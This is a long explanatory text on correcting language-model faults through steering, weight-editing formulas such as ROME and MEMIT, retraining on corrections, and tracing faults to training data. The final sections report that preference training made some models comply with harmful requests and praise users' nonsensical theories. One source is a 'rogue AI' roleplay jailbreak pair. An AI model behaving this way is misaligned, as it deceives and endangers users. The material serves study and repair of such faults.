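Steering normally requires an open-weight model, although one provider hosted a steering service before withdrawing it. The program that serves the model must also support steering. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, needs an extension such as *vLLM Hook v0* (2026). vLLM processes tokens from many users' requests together for speed, so the extension must track which tokens belong to which request, as the documentation for another extension, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, explains. Otherwise, steering meant for one user's request could change the reply to another user.

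Speed is probably not the main obstacle to using steering in live products. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) report that their vLLM-based system runs 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier steering software, and call steering "production-ready" as a result. But faster software doesn't show that steered replies are good enough for customers. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* also calls Steer, a system built by the company Ramp, "production-ready", but Steer is a research playground that earns no revenue. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of steering in a live product.

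The vector must also come from the model it will steer. Another model may have a different number of activations, and the same direction can mean something else in it. Closely related models sometimes share directions. *The Assistant Axis* took directions from two chat models and used them to steer the same models as they were before chat training, which then described themselves as more helpful or agreeable. Even so, developers need to test the steering strength and side effects again after a model update.

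Some steering can be written into the weights, which removes the need for special serving software. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by writing a program that changed some of its weights, mainly to stop it from repeating itself. Many commentators took this for a new way of programming a network. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers show that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Suppose part of a layer multiplies its input a by weights W. Replacing W with W + vuᵀ changes the output from Wa to

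Wa + (u·a)v

The second term is a steering vector v whose strength u·a the model now computes for itself on every run.

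## Editing the model's weights

A weight edit changes a few stored numbers so that the model answers one question differently and, ideally, everything else as before. An edited model needs no special serving software or extra line in the prompt. An edit also takes far less data than ordinary retraining, usually a single corrected example.

### A translation model trained to accept edits

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk et al., 2020) describes two common ways to correct a single mistake. A developer can retrain the model with the corrected example added, which takes a lot of computation, or override the model with a table of corrected outputs, which fails when someone rephrases the input. The researchers instead take small training steps on the faulty example until the output is right.

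These steps also change other outputs, so the researchers prepare the model for edits in advance. Their training minimises

task loss + c₁ × error left after a trial edit + c₂ × change in other outputs after a trial edit

At each training step, the program tries an edit, measures how quickly it works and how much damage it does, and adjusts the unedited weights to improve both in later edits. The constants c₁ and c₂ determine how much these two goals count relative to the task itself.

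One of their tests used German-English translation, with a standard collection of translated talks like the one behind the "dunkel" model. Each edit had a German sentence and a target translation. The editor changed only the decoder's last layer, until the target was more probable than the alternatives that beam search had found. Every edit succeeded. The researchers then measured how much one edit changed the model's BLEU score on the test sentences:

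| Training | BLEU before the edit | Average change from one edit | Steps per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.77 | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| Editable | 34.80 | 0.35 | 3.07 |
| Editable, smaller steps | 34.81 | 0.17 | 5.5 |

The special training did not reduce translation quality, and it more than halved the disturbance. (Some of the further gain in the last row may come from the smaller steps alone.) However, the researchers sampled the targets from the same kind of model instead of using human corrections, so the targets may have been easier to reach than a translator's version. The experiment also measured only side effects, not whether an edit that corrects one sentence corrects similar ones.

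This editor would probably not fix the translation of the "dunkel" sentence. If the translation with "dark" is already more probable than the alternatives, as Strobelt and colleagues believe, the editor stops before its first step. It can correct the model's probabilities, but it can't correct a search that misses the most probable text.

### Deriving ROME's update

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which edits an ordinary trained model with a single formula. ROME treats the feed-forward part of a layer as a memory. The first half turns the activations at a token into a list of numbers k, called the key. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to give the value Wk. At the last token of "The Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value carries information about it, such as its city.

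To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a new matrix W' with W'k = v*, where v* is a value that leads the model to write "Paris". Many matrices satisfy this equation, and ROME uses the one that least changes the values for other keys. Let the columns of K be the keys from a large sample of other text, and the columns of V their values. ROME minimises the total squared difference between W'K and V, subject to W'k = v*.

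Meng and colleagues assume that the original W already fits the sample as well as possible, which means

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

(The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix.) Adding the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for such problems, gives

W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

where Λ is a column of unknown numbers. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (W' − W)C = Λkᵀ, so

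W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into W'k = v* gives Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). The complete update is therefore

W' = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

v* − Wk is the gap between the value the edit should produce and the model's current value. C⁻¹k determines which keys trigger the change and points away from keys common in the sample. The denominator, a scalar, ensures that k receives exactly the full correction. The update has the same form as the W + vuᵀ at the end of the previous section, so it acts like a steering vector that turns on when the current key resembles k.

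ROME averages the key vector k over 50 short random openings that end with the subject, and estimates the covariance matrix C from Wikipedia text. With the model's weights frozen, it optimises the value vector v* to raise the probability of "Paris", penalising changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to the best layer for editing an individual fact.

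### A worked edit

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. The key k = (1, 0) currently gives (1, 0), and it should give v* = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. With a semicolon between rows, the new matrix is

W' = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

The value for any other key q moves by a share of the gap equal to (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). For the similar key (0.8, 0.6), the share is 0.8, so its value moves by (−0.8, 0.8). For (0, 1), which is at right angles to k, the share is zero, so its value doesn't change.

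An identity C is what a sample with one key at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) would produce. The last column of the table shows the same edit when the sample also contains nine keys at (0.8, 0.6):

| Key | Value before | After the edit, C = identity | After the edit, similar key common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Similar: (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) |
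| Right angles: (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) |

C now protects the common key by letting the rare key's value change completely. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leave much more room for an edit to avoid other keys, but the edit can still change the value of a key that resembles k and is rare in the sample.

The formula makes the same change to the similar key, (0.8, 0.6), whatever that key represents. The change is the generalisation a developer wants if the key represents the Space Needle in a differently worded question, but a side effect if it represents another tower.

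Meng and colleagues measured both effects with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false statements. They used false ones because a model may already consider a true correction likely. These are results for GPT-2 XL, as percentages of test prompts:

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred in paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
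| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model still treated Robert Millikan as a physicist, but it wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models invent plausible details like this one. They built ROME to study how models store facts, and say it isn't meant as a practical way to make many changes.

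### Many facts at once

MEMIT, which the same group introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise between new and old values, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. For a layer, the change is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

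Here K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, and K₀ contains the keys to preserve. Suppose W is the identity, the preserved keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an edit tries to change the value for key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The edited layer would then return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two values. In practice, developers choose how much weight the old keys receive. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), 10,000 edits to GPT-J take about nine hours, or a little over three seconds each.

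AlphaEdit tries to avoid the compromise. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, multiply each change by a projection matrix P chosen so that

ΔPK₀ = 0

The protected keys then give exactly the same values as before, whatever the edit. If (0.8, 0.6) is the only protected key in the worked example, its value stays at (0.8, 0.6). But an edit that fully corrects (1, 0) must then move the value for (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33), even further than before. The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, which the researchers build from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. It is also approximate, because a real sample uses almost every direction at least slightly, and AlphaEdit treats the barely used ones as free.

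After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. For similar subjects, the model edited with AlphaEdit preferred the right answer in 67.9% of cases, down from 89.5% before editing, which means that many facts outside the protected sample had changed.

### Storing edits beside the model

Other editors leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately. They need a rule for when to apply an edit, much like the condition on the "dunkel" constraint.

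SERAC keeps a list of edits. A classifier checks whether any edit applies to an input, and if one does, a small second model generates the answer. GRACE stores edited activations for one layer, each with a key and a radius. If the current activations lie within a key's radius, GRACE replaces them with the stored ones. A small radius prevents side effects but misses paraphrases. In the worked example, the distance between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is about 0.63, so a radius of 0.5 would exclude the similar key and a radius of 0.7 would include it.

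WISE makes a copy of a feed-forward matrix and edits the copy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REPAIR*, who build on this design, give the rule for choosing between the two matrices:

score = size of a(W_copy − W)

The activations a are the input to the matrix, so the score measures how differently the copy would respond from the original. When the score is above a threshold, the model uses the copy. Training raises the score for edited questions and lowers it for unrelated ones, but as edits accumulate, the two groups' scores begin to overlap and the model uses the wrong matrix for some questions.

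REPAIR adds a feedback loop. After each round of edits, it tests the stored edits and calculates an error rate for each copy. If a copy's rate is too high, REPAIR deletes it and trains a new one on the failed examples. It also trains similar edits together so that they interfere less. These are results for 1,000 edits to Llama 3:

| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question unchanged |
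|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| MEMIT | 63% | 63% | 62% |
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 45% | 44% | 51% |
| REPAIR | 68% | 65% | 89% |

REPAIR has the best balance, but about a third of its edits no longer work, and it may have changed one in nine unrelated answers. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 65.9% to 63.3% after only 100 edits.

LightEdit also stores edits, but applies them through the prompt and the decoder. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes how LightEdit retrieves the stored facts relevant to a question, adds them to the question, and lowers the probability of the model's old answer during decoding.

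### When the model writes the whole answer

Most of these scores come from tests that make editing look easier than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, then asked the same questions again and let the models write freely. Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 in this test, while published success rates for single edits were around 96%.

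They traced the gap to four features of the usual test. It repeats the prompt used for the edit, without the instructions that normally surround a question. It supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at each step (teacher forcing), so one mistake can't lead to another. It cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, and it gives partial credit for matching tokens. For example, if the model gets only the first token of a three-token answer wrong, teacher forcing replaces it with the correct one before the model predicts the second. The test can then award two thirds of a point for an answer the model would not have written on its own.

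Cutting off the output hid many of the errors. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating the name. Another wrote that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st", as the edit required, but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". When the researchers let Llama 3 stop on its own instead of cutting off its output, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. With ordinary instructions before the question, it fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

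Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. These are the shares of corrected questions for Llama 3:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, free writing | 1,000 edits, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

Fine-tuning kept the most corrections, but by then the model gave almost none of its original answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all of the original answers but corrected almost nothing, probably because even a short instruction before the question moved the activations outside the stored radius.

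A single ROME or MEMIT edit is therefore worth trying on a persistent factual error, as long as the developer reads complete answers afterwards. Later work has begun to test edits this way. *CrispEdit* (2026) has a judge assess freely written answers after 3,000 edits and runs five tests of general ability, and *EtCon* (2025) adds questions that require several steps of reasoning.

### Effects on related facts

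Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model's output should reflect that it is in France and that a visitor from Seattle would need to fly there. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and weight edits often fail to produce them.

A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the reversed sentence has a different subject and so a different key. MEMIT has the same limitation.

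An edited model can return to the old fact when a question combines the edited fact with another one. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes a model that began its answer with the edited fact, then retracted it and gave the one it had originally learned. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that edited opinions also hold less well when the user contradicts them.

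Part of the explanation is that ROME reads the key at the end of the subject's name, here "The Space Needle". A model that writes from left to right computes the activations there before it processes the rest of the sentence, so the key is the same whether the text continues "is in", "is not in" or "was designed by". The edited layer therefore supplies its information about Paris in all three cases, and later layers have to determine whether it is relevant. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated statements and fact-checking questions, and found that even the best methods often succeed through shortcuts of this kind, without the model learning what the new fact means.

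A shared key also makes it hard to change several facts about one subject. The matrix can give only one value for each key, so a single value has to encode the new city, architect and height. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for such edits, but the method's overall score on Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Thousands of edits in a row

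A company that corrects errors as customers report them will make edits one at a time for months. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that successive ROME and MEMIT edits gradually damaged neighbouring facts and erased earlier edits. MEMIT erased about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

AlphaEdit's protection has limits too. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main results after 2,000 edits, but after 5,000 all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48 to 49% of the time, no better than chance on a test that compares two answers. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. GPT-J's editing score recovered to 97.8%, possibly because of an error in the evaluation.

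The method's success also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5 but left Phi-3 and Gemma-2 below 50%, probably because their layers lack the structure that AlphaEdit's formula assumes. Edited models wrote incoherent text even when their other scores were excellent, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the damage mathematically. The researchers calculated upper limits on the size of the weights as edits accumulate. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically if each takes the earlier keys into account. It stays constant if the editor calculates all the edits together from the original weights. The researchers also derived a step-by-step update that gives the same weights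 as calculating the edits together, apart from rounding errors. In their comparison on Llama 3, joint editing still worked after 10,000 edits, while successive MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits failed after 2,000.

A team that keeps the original weights and a list of its edits could get the same benefit by recalculating all the edits together whenever it adds one. It could also remove an edit that turned out to be wrong. But even with joint editing, fewer than 30% of the freely written answers were correct when Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3.

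Other recent papers report results on even longer sequences of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend on the directions in which its weight matrices act most strongly, and that repeated edits disrupt those directions. Their method, REVIVE, protects them and substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies two editors that rescale each edit using statistics from all the earlier ones. Both remained stable over 20,000 edits, and early edits helped later ones. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edit only a sparse set of features found with transcoders, and report that scores on knowledge and mathematics held up after 3,000 edits.

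Other researchers found AlphaEdit's limit only by going beyond the 3,000 edits of the original tests, so these figures also need independent testing with more edits. The specialised methods may not be necessary. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) argues that earlier comparisons used flawed versions of fine-tuning. A corrected version, limited to well-chosen parts of the model, beat the specialised editors and handled 100,000 edits.

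### Faults that have a target

ROME and similar methods need a subject, which supplies the key, and a correct answer, which supplies the value. Errors such as an outdated officeholder, a wrong birthday or a misattributed book meet both requirements. A mistranslated technical term could too, although a glossary entry would be easier to check and remove. Sinitsin and colleagues' editor can take a whole corrected sentence as its target, but someone then has to test whether the correction carries over to other sentences.

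Repetition has no such target, because a model can start repeating itself after almost any text, so no single key identifies the fault, and thousands of different continuations would be acceptable. A model that summarises poorly may omit the main point of one document and exaggerate a detail in another, and the right output depends on the document. A curt tone and an excess of goblins also lack a single target. The change to Qwen's weights described in the previous section reduced repetition, but it altered the model's general behaviour rather than a stored fact. The mistake about 9.8 and 9.11 has a right answer, but correcting that pair wouldn't teach the model to compare other decimals, and Meng and colleagues didn't test ROME on numerical knowledge.

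The sentence in the prompt is still a better way to correct the shop's refund period than an edit to the model's weights. An edit could link the subject "refund period" to the answer "14 days", but a customer who asks "Can I send these back after three weeks?" never mentions that subject, so the edited key may not appear. The edit might also change what the bot says about a manufacturer's own refund period, and later training or compression of the model might undo it.

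## Retraining on corrections or repaired data

A weight edit needs a subject and one right answer, which a curt tone doesn't have, but training needs only examples. If the shop's employee rewrites thirty curt replies about late parcels, a program can adjust the weights until the model gives her versions a higher probability, without anyone having to work out where the curtness comes from. She hopes the model will then be warmer to other customers too, but it may also learn something else her replies have in common, such as an offer of a refund.

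Some interactive tools train the model directly on a user's corrections. Other methods search the training data for the examples that caused the fault, so that someone can remove or change them.

### Correcting a few sentences of a long document

Seq2Seq-Vis gave the analyst a list of cases for a later global fix. *Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2021) adds that fix in a tool called NMTVis. The user uploads a document, a model translates it, and the tool draws each sentence as a line across several scales. The confidence scale is calculated from how the model spread its attention, and the coverage penalty rises when some source words received little attention. Other scales show the sentence's length, how many specialised terms it contains, and how similar it is to a sentence the user has already found to be wrong. The user can, for example, select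 low confidence and a high coverage penalty, and read only the sentences that match.

These measures can reveal omissions that a reader would miss. In one sentence, the model skipped "zweisprachigen" (bilingual) and the English still read well, but the German word had received very little attention. The coverage penalty would be less useful for the "dunkel" sentence, where the model attended strongly to the word but still omitted it.

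In NMTVis, the user corrects a sentence by choosing another branch of the search tree or typing a word, and the beam search continues from there. She can then fine-tune the model on her corrected sentences and have it retranslate the sentences she hasn't accepted yet. Fine-tuning updates only part of the network, which in a transformer is the decoder.

Munz and colleagues tested retraining on corrections with the German Wikipedia article about machine translation. The article contains the abbreviation "MÜ" (for "maschinelle Übersetzung") 29 times, and their models, trained on a general dataset, never translated it as "MT". The researchers corrected fewer than five occurrences, fine-tuned the models and translated the article again. Both the transformer and the LSTM, an older type of network, then translated all or almost all occurrences correctly.

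The correction therefore carried over to about 25 places that nobody had corrected. This was an easy case, though, because the abbreviation has one correct translation throughout the article. A glossary entry would have had the same effect without training. The example also doesn't show whether the retrained models still translated other documents as well as before.

An extended version of the paper, *Visualization-based improvement of neural machine translation* (Munz, Väth and colleagues, 2022), adds a quantitative evaluation by computer. In this evaluation, the measures helped to detect mistranslated sentences, and fine-tuning LSTM models on specialised documents improved translations in the same field and reduced the editing still needed. The fine-tuning results are better evidence for the retraining than the user study, in which 11 visualisation and language-processing experts rated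 the displays and controls of an early prototype, not a retrained model. They gave the prototype 5.6 out of 7 for translating a long document and 4.5 for a short one.

### Training on a single sentence

generAItor, the tool built around a search tree, has a menu entry called "re-train to here". It fine-tunes the model in the background on the text up to the selected word. Spinner and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 with the sentence "After you've watched this movie, you'll be deaf". At first, "deaf" was only the 1,964th most likely word in that position, with a probability of 0.000012. After four training steps on this one sentence, it was the most likely word, with a probability of 0.315.

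They also tried other sentences, and these are the probabilities of the last word:

| Sentence | Before | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| After you've watched this movie you'll be deaf | 0.000012 | 0.00018 | 0.010 |
| The american bullfrog is the largest animal | 0.046 | 0.261 | 0.829 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.0008 for "deaf" after two steps, without explaining the difference.)

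The bullfrog sentence is false as written, but two training steps still made its last word by far the most likely one. Training on a correction includes no check that the correction is true.

The bullfrog example also illustrates a warning from Spinner and colleagues that overfitting is more likely when the target word already has a fairly high probability. A model overfits when it adapts so closely to its training examples that it does worse on other text. Two steps multiplied the odds, p / (1 − p), of "deaf" by about 860 and those of "animal" by only about 100. But "animal" started at nearly 5%, so even the smaller increase left little probability for any other word. The same number of steps can therefore be too few for one correction and too many for another.

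These figures measure only the sentence the model trained on. After four steps, "deaf" might also be the most likely word after "When you've read this book, you'll be", where it is unwanted. Spinner and colleagues write that they didn't see the model lose its ability to handle other contexts, but they report no measurements. They did notice that training had changed the probabilities of "hooked" and "able" in the same position, although nobody had corrected either word.

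A second test used film reviews to find out whether the model learns anything that carries over to new text. Spinner and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 from scratch 100 times, on 20 reviews the first time, 40 the second and so on up to 2,000. After each run, they measured how well the model predicted the reviews it had trained on and 25,000 others. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp( average of −ln P(token) )

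A perplexity of 40 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was mostly between 25 and 30 on the training reviews and between 40 and 45 on the new ones. The gap indicates that part of what the model learned was specific to the reviews it had seen. But perplexity on the new reviews tended to fall as the number of training reviews grew, so part of what the model learned carried over to new reviews. A few hundred reviews were enough to see this.

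The test covers only film reviews, and a model trained on them might predict other text less well. It also measures how well the model predicts reviews, and a model can improve at that while still inventing facts about films.

generAItor lets users save snapshots of the model for this reason. If further training leaves the model unable to write meaningful text, the user can go back to an earlier state. The tool doesn't determine when that point has come, so she has to notice it herself. Spinner and colleagues left retraining out of their user study for lack of time, so nobody has shown that users do notice.

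### Using one correction for both the search and the weights

A correction can also change the current sentence and the model at the same time. Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2019), in *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation*, built a translation system that stops partway through a sentence and asks about the words it is unsure of. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

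H = −Σ P(w) ln P(w)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. H is zero if one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The system asks the user about a word when H exceeds 1. In the invented numbers for the "dunkel" sentence, "to" had a probability of 0.36 and "dark" 0.34. If ten other words share the remaining 0.30 equally, H is about 1.8, so the system would ask about "to".

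The user can keep the word, delete it or, in one version of the system, substitute another. This choice constrains the beam search, which discards any partial translation that violates it. It also sets a training reward of 0.5 for a kept or substituted word and −0.1 for a deleted one. The system immediately adjusts its weights to make rewarded words more probable and deleted ones less so, then continues the translation.

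Lam and colleagues first trained models on European Parliament proceedings, then adapted them to news commentary with about 18,000 to 19,000 sentences of simulated feedback. A program played the user by comparing each uncertain word with a reference translation. The final test used new sentences and ordinary greedy decoding without any of the user's rules, so it measured what had changed in the weights:

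| Training on news | BLEU, French to English | BLEU, German to English | Average edits per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 22.7 | |
| Keep and delete | 28.2 | 25.3 | 13 to 14 |
| Keep, delete and substitute | 28.5 | 26.9 | 7 to 8 |
| Complete reference translations | 29.1 | 27.4 | |

With substitutions, the models got almost 90% of the improvement that complete translations gave, from seven or eight edits in sentences averaging about 23 words. Keeping and deleting alone achieved 79% of that improvement for French and 55% for German. But a real translator takes longer to supply a word than to click "delete", so counting edits doesn't measure the time saved.

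In one example, a correction affected the search and the model's weights differently. The model translated "Menge" as "amount", which is right, but the reference had "quantity", so the simulated user deleted "amount". The search rule blocked only that word, but the weight update also made similar words less probable, including "quantity". The system next tried "volume" and then "supply", both worse than "amount". Lam and colleagues think this kind of exploration helps in the long run, but within a single sentence a weight update can make the word the user wants less probable. A human translator would probably have accepted "amount", and the researchers planned studies with real users.

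### Looking for faults that the repair introduced

A fine-tuned model can pass a test for the original fault by learning a shortcut. Suppose the employee trains the bot on her thirty replies, and it then apologises for every late parcel. It may also apologise to a customer who writes "My parcel came a day early, thank you!", because it has linked the apology to the word "parcel".

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a tool designed to address this problem. A language model proposes test inputs similar to those the user has collected, AdaTest runs them through the faulty model, and the user keeps the ones that reveal real failures. A developer fine-tunes the faulty model on these inputs. Testing then resumes on the repaired model with new inputs that might reveal a shortcut, and any failures are added to the next round of training.

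In experiments on eight tasks, AdaTest made users five to ten times as effective at finding faults as existing approaches did, and helped them repair faults without adding new ones. The evidence that no new faults were added depends on how thoroughly the search after the repair covers the inputs the repair could have affected. Because the proposed inputs aren't a random sample of what customers write, a retest that finds no faults doesn't give an error rate.

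### Tracing a fault to its training examples

Adding corrections is an indirect remedy if the existing training data teaches the fault. Many developers finish a model's training with preference data, a collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( P(chosen) / P₀(chosen) ) − ln( P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ) ] )

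P₀ is an answer's probability before this stage of training, and P is its probability now. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't include the reason for the choice, so the model can also learn anything else the chosen answers share.

Something like this happened to OLMo 2 7B, an open model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI). After DPO, it complied with harmful requests it had refused before, as long as the prompt also contained an instruction about form. For example, it complied with a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words", but still refused the same request without the word limit.

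Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how the company traced this to particular examples. The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They ran both answers to each prompt through the earlier model, subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the compliant answer, and averaged the differences. The resulting vector b represents the change in behaviour. They did the same for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the chosen one's to get a vector d, and ranked the pairs by

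similarity = (b · d) / ( |b| × |d| )

This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Near the top were harmful prompts for which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. To test whether these pairs had caused the fault, the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO from the earlier model:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful replies |
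|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Leave out the answers of the four worst of the 20 models that had written the data | 84% |

Removing the pairs didn't reduce scores on mathematics or instruction-following, but swapping the labels slightly reduced the mathematics score. The tests used 120 new prompts of the same form, with 100 replies to each. The three changes would leave about 37, 22 and 16 of every 100 harmful replies the original model gave.

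Having a model judge read the data also reduced harmful replies, and worked better than Goodfire's ranking when the researchers removed only a few pairs. At 30,000 pairs, Goodfire's ranking worked better. It also cost about $30 to run, compared with $500 for the judge.

This is strong evidence for one fault in one model, but removing suspicious examples doesn't always work so well. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test on 25,000 fine-tuning examples. The test scored every example for several unwanted behaviours using four families of methods, including some based on Goodfire's, then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and compared the result with random removal. Filtering worked much less well than expected.

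### Predicting a fault before training

Someone has to notice a fault before it can be traced backwards. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before DPO began, what a model would learn from it. They used Dolci, the collection of about 260,000 preference pairs on which Ai2 trained its Olmo 3 models.

The method uses sparse autoencoder features. A program runs both answers of every pair through the model and records which features are active in each. It sorts the features into 814 clusters that tend to be active together, and the pairs into 512 groups with similar content. For each pair and each cluster of features, it then calculates

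u = average of +1 (feature active only in the chosen answer), −1 (only in the rejected answer) or 0 (both or neither)

and compares one group of pairs with the rest:

Δ = average u in the group − average u in all other pairs

Suppose the shop has collected preference pairs, and one feature is active when a reply promises a refund. In 60% of the pairs about late parcels, the feature is active only in the chosen reply, and in 10% it is active only in the rejected one, so u averages 0.50. In the other pairs, u averages 0.05, so Δ is 0.45. The employee therefore has good reason to expect that training will make the bot promise refunds to customers with late parcels. Subtracting the average of the other pairs removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, chosen replies may activate more features because they are longer.

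The program also calculates Δ separately for two halves of the data. An interactive viewer from Goodfire marks a result as probable noise if its sign differs between the halves.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predictions for whole clusters of features explained 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts what will change for a particular kind of prompt, explained 58%. Such narrow changes are harder to predict because the relevant prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for questions unlike those in the training data.

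Research on other behaviours supports the general idea. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose during ordinary fine-tuning and fell during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO from the data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74. But a prediction can be badly wrong about the size of a change even when it gets the direction right. In one test, the method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that an unwanted behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, but after training it appeared 63.4% of the time. A developer can use such a prediction to decide which examples to read, but not to conclude that a problem will be small.

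In Dolci, the method found many pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the work, gives an example in which the user asks a "rogue AI" in a fictional world without ethics to find a dealer. The chosen answer played along and the rejected one refused. Models trained on the data did become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

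Other groups of examples caused faults that hardly anyone would think to test for. After DPO, the model praised users for nonsensical theories about physics and added links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Changing what the data teaches

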